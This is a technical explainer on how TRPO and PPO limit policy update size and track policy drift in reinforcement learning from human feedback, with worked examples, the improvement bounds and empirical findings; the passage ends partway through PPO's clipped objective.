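# Trust-region and proximal policy optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback: limiting update size and tracking policy drift

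## How a language model is trained on human feedback, and what counts as a policy change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then writes new answers for the second model to score. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year. RLHF has since become one stage of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether mathematics or code is correct. That last stage uses largely the same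 algorithms as RLHF, and most recent work on those algorithms has been done for that stage.

In RLHF the model generates its own training data, so each update changes what the next batch will contain, whereas in supervised learning the dataset is fixed. A bad update therefore worsens the data the model would need to recover. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017), limit how much the model may change at a time. Understanding what this limit controls requires knowing how the training loop works and what counts as a change.

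### Once round the loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives what is still the standard outline. OpenAI's researchers started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on answers that hired labellers had written. They then showed labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. From the rankings they trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The training fits these numbers so that the gap between two scores gives the probability of a human preference:

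$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A gap of two points, for example, corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities. The target is also noisy, because the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds in rounds. Each round starts with a batch of prompts, which the InstructGPT team drew from a pool of 31,000. The model samples a response to each prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores each finished response. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, uses them to calculate a direction in which to move the model's parameters, and takes one or more small steps in that direction. The updated model writes the responses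 for the next round.

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the state for a language model as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. Appending that token to the text gives the new state. A complete response sampled in this way is a rollout. In PPO, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes it, the reward arrives only with the last token.

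One can also treat the whole response as a single action. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines a policy this way, as a map from prompts to distributions over complete responses. Working systems often mix the two views. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, gave one reward to an entire summary but counted each token as a time step. Both views describe the same underlying model, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but they lead to different measures of policy change.

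### From a score to an update

A raw score makes a poor training signal. If every response to an easy prompt scores 5, a score of 5 gives no reason to favour one response over another. What the algorithm needs is the advantage, the amount by which an action turned out better than expected from that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward from $s$ when the policy picks the action. PPO usually estimates $V$ with a value function, an extra network about as large as the language model, so each token can have its own advantage.

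Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. For example, suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem, each scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about +2.65 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.38. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers get the same score, and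 some researchers have proposed dropping the division for that reason.

The advantages then enter the policy gradient, the direction in which the parameters $\theta$ should move to raise the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts from } \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in this direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The formula uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ to turn the gradient of an average into an average of gradients. This is useful because sampling a token is not differentiable, but the average can be estimated by sampling many responses, scoring them and averaging the resulting gradients.

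The important part for update size is the subscript on the expectation, which means that the average is taken over rollouts from $\pi_\theta$, the policy at its current parameters. One step changes $\pi_\theta$, so the batch in memory then comes from the old policy. Strictly, a batch is therefore valid for only one step. But sampling is slow, and Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice.

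"On-policy" and "online" are easy to confuse. Training is on-policy, in the strict sense, when the data come from exactly the policy being updated. Lambert notes that work on preference training uses the term more loosely, to include responses from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint from before preference training began. Training is online when it uses responses generated during the run rather than a dataset assembled beforehand. An online run that takes four steps per batch is off-policy, in the strict sense, for the last three, because the first step has already changed the policy.

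*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, used "online" in yet another sense, to mean gathering new human comparisons during policy training and retraining the reward model on them. The InstructGPT procedure also allowed for this, but most of its comparisons were of responses from the supervised models. As the policy moves away from those models, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data.

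### Four policies

The phrase "the old policy" is ambiguous, so it helps to distinguish four policies. The current policy is the one being trained. The behaviour policy is the one that generated the rollouts. The proximal policy is the recent policy from which the algorithm measures the size of an update. The reference policy is a frozen copy of an earlier model. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), it is typically a snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning.

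Standard PPO uses the same policy as both the behaviour policy, used to correct for the origin of the data, and the proximal policy, used to control how fast the trained policy changes. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, argued that these roles are separate. The behaviour policy must be the one that produced the data, but the proximal policy only needs to be recent, even if it produced none of the data.

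All four are identical at the start of a run and differ later. In the table below, $\pi_n$ is the policy after $n$ gradient steps, and each batch is used for four steps.

| Moment in the run | Current | Proximal | Behaviour | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch ready, no step yet | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ |
| Three steps into the first batch | $\pi_3$ | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ |
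| Second batch ready | $\pi_4$ | $\pi_4$ | $\pi_4$ | $\pi_0$ |
| Two steps into the second batch | $\pi_6$ | $\pi_4$ | $\pi_4$ | $\pi_0$ |
| The same, but the sampler still ran the original weights | $\pi_6$ | $\pi_4$ | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ |

The case in the last row is normal in large training systems, which sample on one set of machines and update on another, so the samplers' weights lag behind. Even when the weights are identical, the sampling and training software compute slightly different token probabilities, so the first row is an idealisation.

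### Ratio, total variation and KL divergence

A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, is enough to show how one measures the distance between two such policies. A language model computes a number called a logit for each token and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum. Suppose that in some state the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that the model samples B, and that B has an advantage of 1. For a softmax, the policy gradient on the logits is one minus the probability for the sampled token, and minus the probability for each of the others, which gives −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. A learning rate of 0.5 halves these changes. The result of the update is:

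| Token | Before | After | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.391 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.427 | 1.42 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.91 |

The last column is the probability of the token under the current policy divided by its probability under the earlier one:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's starts at 1 for every token. It is used first for importance sampling. Weighting each old sample of B by 1.42 and each old sample of A by 0.78 turns averages over the old data into estimates for the new policy. PPO's clipped objective uses the same ratio and stops rewarding a change once the ratio leaves a set interval. Each ratio describes only one token. The average ratio under the old policy is always exactly 1, however far the policy has moved, so it cannot measure drift.

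Total variation (TV) compares the two distributions as wholes:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|$$

In the example, the total variation (TV) distance is half of 0.109 + 0.127 + 0.018, or 0.127. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any event, which here is choosing B. TV is 0 when the policies are identical and 1 when they never produce the same output.

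The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log probability ratio:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.038 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) with the new policy first and 0.036 with the old policy first. The two values are close because the change is small. A larger change can separate them. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats with the new policy first and 0.10 with the old policy first. The version of PPO that penalises KL puts the old policy first, as the formulas in Hilton and colleagues show. The usual penalty for departing from the reference policy puts the current policy first, so it heavily penalises text that the reference policy would hardly ever produce.

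The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratios of the tokens add up. The KL divergence between two policies' distributions over responses therefore equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences along responses sampled from the first policy. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.05 nats for a 50-token reply and 10 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. A reported KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

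No one can sum over all possible responses, so training software samples a response from the current policy and adds up the log ratios of its tokens. In the toy example, a single draw from the new policy gives −0.25, +0.35 or −0.10, depending on the token. A single estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is, and the average over many draws approaches 0.038.

### Why not measure the parameters?

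Parameter distance is a poor measure of how much a policy's behaviour changes. This is the drawback of limiting how far the parameters move, as a small learning rate roughly does, even though it would be simpler. Suppose a softmax over two tokens has the logits as its parameters. With both logits at 0, each token has a probability of 0.5, and raising the first logit by 1 takes its probability to 0.73, a TV of 0.23. With the first logit at 6 and the second at 0, the same step takes the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9991, a TV of 0.0016, which is about 150 times smaller. Adding 0.71 to both logits is also a step of about length 1, but it changes neither probability. In a real model, all prompts also share the same parameters, so a step that barely changes the answers in the batch may substantially change answers to other prompts.

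For this reason TRPO and PPO measure the size of an update by the change in the model's output probabilities. This change can be measured from two earlier policies. The distance from the policy that generated the data determines whether the batch still supports valid estimates, and the distance from the starting model shows how much of that model's behaviour the run has replaced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, also separates these two distances. In its account, PPO restricts each update relative to the previous policy, while a separate penalty keeps the model near the reference policy.

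A tight limit on the distance between successive policies does not bound the distance from the starting policy. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first, and each of a hundred updates raises the first token's logit by 0.05. No single update changes either probability by more than 1.25 percentage points, and the hundred KL divergences between successive policies sum to about 0.01 nats. But the second token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.007, and the final policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.65 nats.

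## Why large updates can lower performance: the improvement bound and TRPO

The policy gradient gives the best direction for an infinitesimal change. Real updates are finite, and one that is too large can lower the expected reward even when the gradient is exact.

A policy that generates only two tokens shows how. The first token is X or Y, and the second is B or C. The reward is 1 for XB, 4 for YC and 0 for the other two sequences. Let $p$ be the probability of Y and $q$ the probability of B. Suppose the model is too simple to condition the second token on the first, so $q$ is the same after X and after Y. At the start, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, so the expected reward is 0.65.

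Judging by the old policy's data, both probabilities should rise. The average reward is 2 after Y and 0.5 after X, so raising $p$ by $\Delta p$ adds $1.5\,\Delta p$. Choosing B gains 1 after X, which happens 90% of the time, and loses 4 after Y, which happens the other 10%, so raising $q$ by $\Delta q$ adds $0.5\,\Delta q$. The predicted gain from both changes is therefore $1.5\,\Delta p + 0.5\,\Delta q$. The true gain is lower by $5\,\Delta p\,\Delta q$.

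| Change in $p$ | Change in $q$ | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.050 | 0.0485 |
| +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| +0.9 | +0.3 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| +0.9 | +0.5 | 1.60 | −0.65 |

The update in the last row has the largest predicted gain, but the resulting policy always writes YB and earns no reward. B was the better choice only while Y was rare, and the same update made Y certain. A large language model can tell the two contexts apart, but it uses the same parameters for both, so an update that helps in common contexts can still lower performance in rare ones.

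### The performance difference identity

The theory behind TRPO comes from robotics and game playing, where an episode may have no fixed end. It therefore discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these weights add up to 100, so the policy is in effect optimised over about the next 100 steps.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that gives the exact difference in expected reward between any two policies. The derivation is short. The advantage $A_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ of an action under the old policy $\pi$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$. Now let the new policy $\pi'$ generate a trajectory, and add up these terms with their discounts. Every value term except the first appears twice with opposite signs and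 cancels. What remains is the total discounted reward of the new policy minus $V_\pi(s_0)$, the value of the starting state under the old one. Averaging over trajectories gives

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

where $d_{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in state $s$.

The advantages in this formula belong to the old policy, so its rollouts provide the data to estimate them. However, the formula averages over states that the new policy visits, and the data contain only states that the old policy visited. This mismatch would not matter if the new policy had a non-negative expected advantage in every state, because the sum would then be non-negative under any weighting of the states. With a neural network and a finite sample, the expected advantage will almost inevitably be negative in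 some states, and the damage depends on how often the new policy visits them.

Kakade and Langford also pointed out that a policy can have almost no advantage left to gain in the states it visits and still be far from optimal, because the large advantages are in states it rarely reaches. In their two-state example, plain gradient ascent made the policy spend less and less time in the state where it most needed to learn, until the probability of being there had fallen from 0.2 to about one in ten million. Limiting update size does not address this problem. Kakade and Langford's remedy was to start episodes from a deliberately spread-out set of states.

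### The surrogate objective

The obvious workaround is to use the old policy's states anyway. This gives the surrogate objective:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

The probability ratio corrects for the new policy choosing different actions within each state, but not for it visiting different states. Multiplying together the ratios of all the earlier actions in the trajectory would in principle correct for that too, but the product has very high variance. Over a hundred tokens, it is about 132 if each ratio is 1.05 and about 0.006 if each is 0.95. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives this variance as the reason for also using one ratio per token in language-model training.

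The surrogate and the true objective agree to first order, since they have the same value and gradient at $\pi' = \pi$. A small change of policy affects the true objective by changing both the actions taken and how often each state is visited. The second effect multiplies each state's change in frequency by the expected advantage in that state. Because a policy's expected advantage over itself is zero in every state, this effect appears only at second order. In the two-token example it is the term $-5\,\Delta p\,\Delta q$. A small enough step that raises the surrogate must therefore raise the true reward, but first-order agreement does not determine how small the step must be.

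### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's answer was a rule for mixing policies. The older method, greedy policy iteration, replaces the policy outright with one that picks the highest-value action in every state. This always works when the values are exact, but when they are approximate, performance can fall by as much as $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the values. At a discount of 0.99, if the value function is accurate to within 1% of its full range in every state, the bound still allows a loss of 198% of that range. No loss can exceed 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

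Conservative policy iteration moves only part of the way. It finds a policy $\pi'$ that chooses better actions on average, though not necessarily in every state, and then blends it into the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = (1-w)\,\pi(a\mid s) + w\,\pi'(a\mid s)$$

If $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of $\pi'$ over the states that the old policy visits, and values are scaled to lie between 0 and $R$, then the weight $w = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees an improvement of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. If $\mathbb{A}$ is a tenth of $R$ and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, the safe weight is 0.00025. The new policy then takes the improved action once in 4,000 choices, and the guaranteed gain is 0.125% of $R$. Kakade and Langford remark that their underlying bound is exact in a two-state example, so better algebra could not remove the need for this caution.

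The mixture is also poorly suited to neural networks. A blend of two networks' output probabilities generally can't be produced by a single network of the same design, so an implementation would have to store every policy it had mixed in.

### TRPO's lower bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any pair of policies. In place of the mixing weight they put the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, $\alpha = \max_s \text{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi'(\cdot\mid s))$. With $A_{\max}$ for the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, their Theorem 1 is

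$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

The main proof compares the old and new policies as if they ran with the same random numbers. If two action distributions have a total variation (TV) distance of $\alpha$, they can be sampled together so that they produce the same action with probability $1-\alpha$. The two policies then follow identical trajectories until they first choose different actions.

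1. In any single state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$ in size. When the policies agree, the new one gains nothing over the old. They disagree with probability at most $\alpha$, and a disagreement changes the advantage by at most $2A_{\max}$.
2. The surrogate is wrong at step $t$ only if the policies have already disagreed at an earlier step, since otherwise both are in the same state. The probability of that is at most $\alpha t$. If it has happened, the two expected advantages differ by at most twice the figure from step 1, so the error at step $t$ is at most $4\alpha^2 t A_{\max}$.
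3. Adding up these errors with their discounts, and using $\sum_t \gamma^t t = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, gives the penalty in the theorem.

The penalty is quadratic because an error requires the new policy to differ from the old one twice, first to reach an unfamiliar state and then in how it acts there. Similarly, the harm in the two-token example comes from changing both tokens at once.

Schulman and colleagues then replaced the squared TV with the KL divergence, which is never smaller. This gives $J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}$, with the same coefficient $C = 4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Sun, Ellis and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* that Pinsker's inequality, a sharper inequality between the two measures, halves the coefficient.

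An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at each update can never make the policy worse. At the old policy the divergence is zero, so the lower bound equals the true performance. The maximum of the bound is therefore at least as high as the old policy's performance, and the new policy's true performance is at least as high as the bound. The algorithm does not need to find the maximum, because any policy with a bound above the old performance is an improvement.

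The argument depends on three conditions that no real training run meets. First, the advantages must be exact. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) shows that when they are estimated, the penalty on policy change must grow with the largest error in the estimates. Second, the averages must be free of sampling noise. Third, the limit on policy change must hold in every state, including states that never appear in the data. A language model has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

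### How small the guaranteed steps are

At a discount of 0.99, the penalty coefficient $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600, so the lower bound is the surrogate minus $39{,}600\,\alpha^2 A_{\max}$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage. By step 1 of the proof, the expected advantage in a state is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$. The discount weights add up to 100, so the predicted gain is at most $200\,\alpha A_{\max}$. The penalty exceeds this maximum once $\alpha$ passes about 0.005, and beyond that point the bound cannot guarantee an improvement.

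So even in the most favourable case, the theorem guarantees improvement only if the probability of any event, in any state, changes by no more than half a percentage point. In practice, predicted gains are far below the ceiling, and the permitted change shrinks in proportion. A predicted gain of a tenth of the ceiling permits a change of a twentieth of a percentage point. The coefficient also grows without limit as the discount approaches 1, the value commonly used in language-model training, so bounds for long text responses have to use the response length instead of the discount.

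Schulman and colleagues noted that the steps would be very small with the coefficient given by their theorem. The bound is still the usual starting point for justifying limits on policy change. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which covers current methods for language models, begins its theory with this bound.

### The practical algorithm

TRPO keeps the form of the theorem and changes almost every part. The first change replaces the penalty with a hard limit. Schulman and colleagues found it difficult to choose a smaller penalty coefficient that worked reliably, whereas a fixed limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence worked across tasks. The second replaces the maximum over states with the average over states in the data:

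$$\max_{\theta}\; L_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big] \le \delta$$

The trust region is the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. Because the constraint limits the average change across states, a policy can satisfy it and still change drastically in a few rare states.

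The theorem's penalty for a given policy change is also proportional to the largest advantage, whereas TRPO's limit $\delta$ stays the same whatever the advantages are. Sun and colleagues argue that TRPO can therefore fail when a few advantages are very large, even if the divergence is well controlled. Their alternative caps each sample's contribution to the objective, which is the advantage times the ratio's excess over 1. It beat TRPO and PPO on every simulated robot task they tried except Hopper. Normalising the advantages within a batch, as GRPO does for each prompt, weakens the objection, although a single unusual response can still have a large advantage.

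The remaining problem is to solve the constrained maximisation for a network with many parameters. TRPO approximates the surrogate by a straight line, $g^\top\Delta\theta$, where $g$ is its gradient. The KL divergence needs a curve, because it is zero at the old policy and cannot go below zero, which makes its slope there zero as well. Its leading term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

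$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^\top\big]$$

The matrix records how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the output probabilities. The solution of the approximate problem is

$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

The direction $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. It takes long steps in directions that barely affect the policy and short ones in directions that affect it strongly. In the earlier softmax over two tokens, with the second logit now fixed at 0, $F$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first token's probability. A KL limit of 0.01 allows the first logit to move by 0.28 if it starts at 0, but by 2.85 if it starts at 6, where changing it barely affects the probabilities.

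Inverting $F$ directly is impractical for all but tiny networks. A policy with 33,500 parameters, the size that Schulman and colleagues used for Atari games, has a Fisher matrix with over a billion entries, and a language model with seven billion parameters would have one with about $5\times10^{19}$. TRPO therefore avoids forming the matrix and uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves $Fx = g$ iteratively and needs only products of $F$ with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and ten were enough in practice. Computing all ten on a tenth of the data took roughly as much computation as one gradient on the full data.

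TRPO ends each update with a line search. Its linear approximation of the surrogate and quadratic approximation of the KL divergence are accurate only near the old policy, so TRPO checks the proposed step by computing the actual surrogate and KL divergence on the batch. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence is over the limit, TRPO shrinks the step and checks again. If no step passes, it keeps the old policy, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

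The two-token softmax shows why the test matters. If the update lowers the logit from 6 by the permitted 2.85, the second token's probability rises from 0.25% to 4.1%, and the true KL divergence is 0.032, more than three times the limit. Halving the step reduces the divergence to 0.004, which is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

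### The 2015 experiments

The first tests used simulated robots that had to learn to swim, hop and walk, and the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. The robots' policies were networks with 364 to 8,206 parameters, the KL limit was 0.01 and the discount factor was 0.99. Averaged over five runs, TRPO solved all four tasks. The most informative comparison was with Kakade's earlier natural policy gradient, which moves in the same direction but fixes a penalty coefficient instead of a KL limit. Even with the best of several step sizes, it never learned to hop or walk forwards. Because the two methods differed in little else, this is good evidence that enforcing the KL limit at every update mattered on these tasks.

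The evidence for replacing the maximum divergence with the average is more limited. Schulman and colleagues could compute the maximum only for the cart-pole problem, where the policy had six parameters. With the maximum constraint, the policy learned somewhat more slowly than with the average, but the results were otherwise much the same.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also reports results for policies trained to play seven Atari games from screen images. Each game took 500 updates and about 30 hours on a 16-core computer, and each version of the algorithm was run once per game. The single path version learned from ordinary trajectories. The vine version went back to selected states and tried several actions from each, which gives better advantage estimates but requires a simulator that can return to any state. On four games, the better of the two versions scored higher than deep Q-learning,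 a leading method at the time. On Breakout, the better version scored 34 points, against 168 for deep Q-learning. Neither version beat the strongest earlier system, which combined tree search with supervised learning, on any of the seven games. The paper claimed that a single method could handle both robots and games, and the scores support that better than they would support a claim that TRPO outperforms other methods.

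### A bound for the average divergence

The theorem of 2015 limits the worst state and the algorithm limits the average one, so at first the theorem did not cover the algorithm at all. Achiam closed this gap in 2016, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed the result as part of a method for keeping a separate cost within limits. Let $\bar{A}_{\max}$ be the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Then

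$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_\pi(s,a) - \frac{2\gamma \bar{A}_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\text{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\right]$$

The proof directly bounds the shift in the distribution of visited states. The total shift, summed over states, is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the TV between the policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. Multiplying by $\bar{A}_{\max}$ bounds the surrogate's error. The bound now measures the policy change by this average, which one can estimate from the old policy's rollouts. In exchange, the TV enters to the first power instead of being squared. One still could not compute the bound from data, because $\bar{A}_{\max}$ includes a maximum over states.

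From this follows a worst case for a single TRPO update. Leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and has a predicted gain of zero, so the best policy in the trust region has a predicted gain of at least zero. Pinsker's inequality turns the KL limit into a limit on the average TV, and the result is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

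With TRPO's own settings, a KL limit of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the bound permits a loss of up to $1{,}400\,\bar{A}_{\max}$. The performance difference identity expresses the change in performance as a discounted sum of expected advantages, each at most $\bar{A}_{\max}$ in magnitude, with weights that add up to 100. No update can therefore lose more than $100\,\bar{A}_{\max}$, so the trust-region guarantee is fourteen times weaker than the one that holds without a trust region.

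The bound would improve on the trivial bound only if the KL limit were below about 0.00005, some 200 times tighter than the limit in use. The experiments of Achiam and colleagues used the same KL limit with a discount of 0.995, which makes the guarantee 28 times weaker than the trivial bound. This does not make the updates dangerous, since the guarantee covers the worst case and does not predict what will usually happen. In practice TRPO usually improved steadily, but the theorem cannot explain why.

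### What explains the results in practice

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the parts of the theory separately on simulated robots. Standard implementations estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. These estimates were poor compared with a reference gradient computed from ten million pairs, and sometimes pointed in an unrelated or even opposite direction. The value network, which should supply accurate baselines for the advantages, was off by about 50% on a walking task. The surrogate tracked the true reward fairly well early in training, but later, at the usual sample size, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more samples, TRPO's surrogate tracked the true reward again, which suggests that the immediate problem was sampling noise more than the shift in states that the theorem addresses.

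Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, doubt that trust regions are the main reason for the success of TRPO and PPO. They point out that a linear objective always has its maximum on the edge of the trust region, so TRPO attempts the largest permitted step every time, while the theory favours very small steps. They instead credit the separate loop in which TRPO trains its value network. In common software libraries, this loop takes between 5 and 80 steps per update, while the plain policy gradient takes one. With more value steps, the plain method matched or beat PPO on all the standard robot-control benchmarks they tried.

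That finding is hard to apply to language models, because GRPO has no value network to improve. Update size also clearly matters for these models. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than usual, and GRPO collapsed. Their method predicts how far each update would move the objective and the policy, and drops the tokens that contribute most to abrupt shifts. It discarded fewer than 8% of tokens, remained stable under the same aggressive settings and needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO did under ordinary ones. Because the method tracks the curvature of the reward as well as the change in policy, the result does not isolate the effect of a KL limit.

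Even this method models only the network's last layer, because the full Fisher matrix is far too large for a language model. TRPO uses conjugate gradients to avoid storing the matrix, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes that the method still takes a lot of computation, because every update needs repeated Fisher-vector products and the line search adds further passes through the model. The more common solution is to leave out the Fisher matrix. *ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) describes PPO and GRPO as approximating a natural gradient step by taking several ordinary gradient steps on an objective that gives no incentive for large changes in probability.

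## How PPO's clipped objective works and what it leaves unlimited

PPO replaces TRPO's constrained update with ordinary gradient steps on a modified objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives practical reasons for abandoning the second-order step. That step is complicated to program, and it does not work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with a network that shares parameters between the policy and the value function. PPO requires changing only a few lines of a plain policy-gradient program.

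PPO also takes many more steps on each batch. In the 2017 robot experiments, each batch held 2,048 state-action pairs. The algorithm split it into minibatches of 64 and went through the whole batch ten times (ten epochs), taking 320 gradient steps before collecting new data. Only the first of these steps is strictly on-policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model training.

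Without a limit, this reuse can change the policy too much. The surrogate objective is linear in the probability ratio, so a token with a positive advantage adds more to the objective as its probability rises. If the token started at a probability of 0.01, its ratio can rise to 100, even if its advantage estimate is noisy. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated plain policy-gradient steps on one batch often produced destructively large updates.

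### The clipped objective

PPO's main version limits the credit that each sample can earn:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any probability ratio $\rho_t$ outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With the usual clip range of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Outside it, there are four cases:

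| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient from this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

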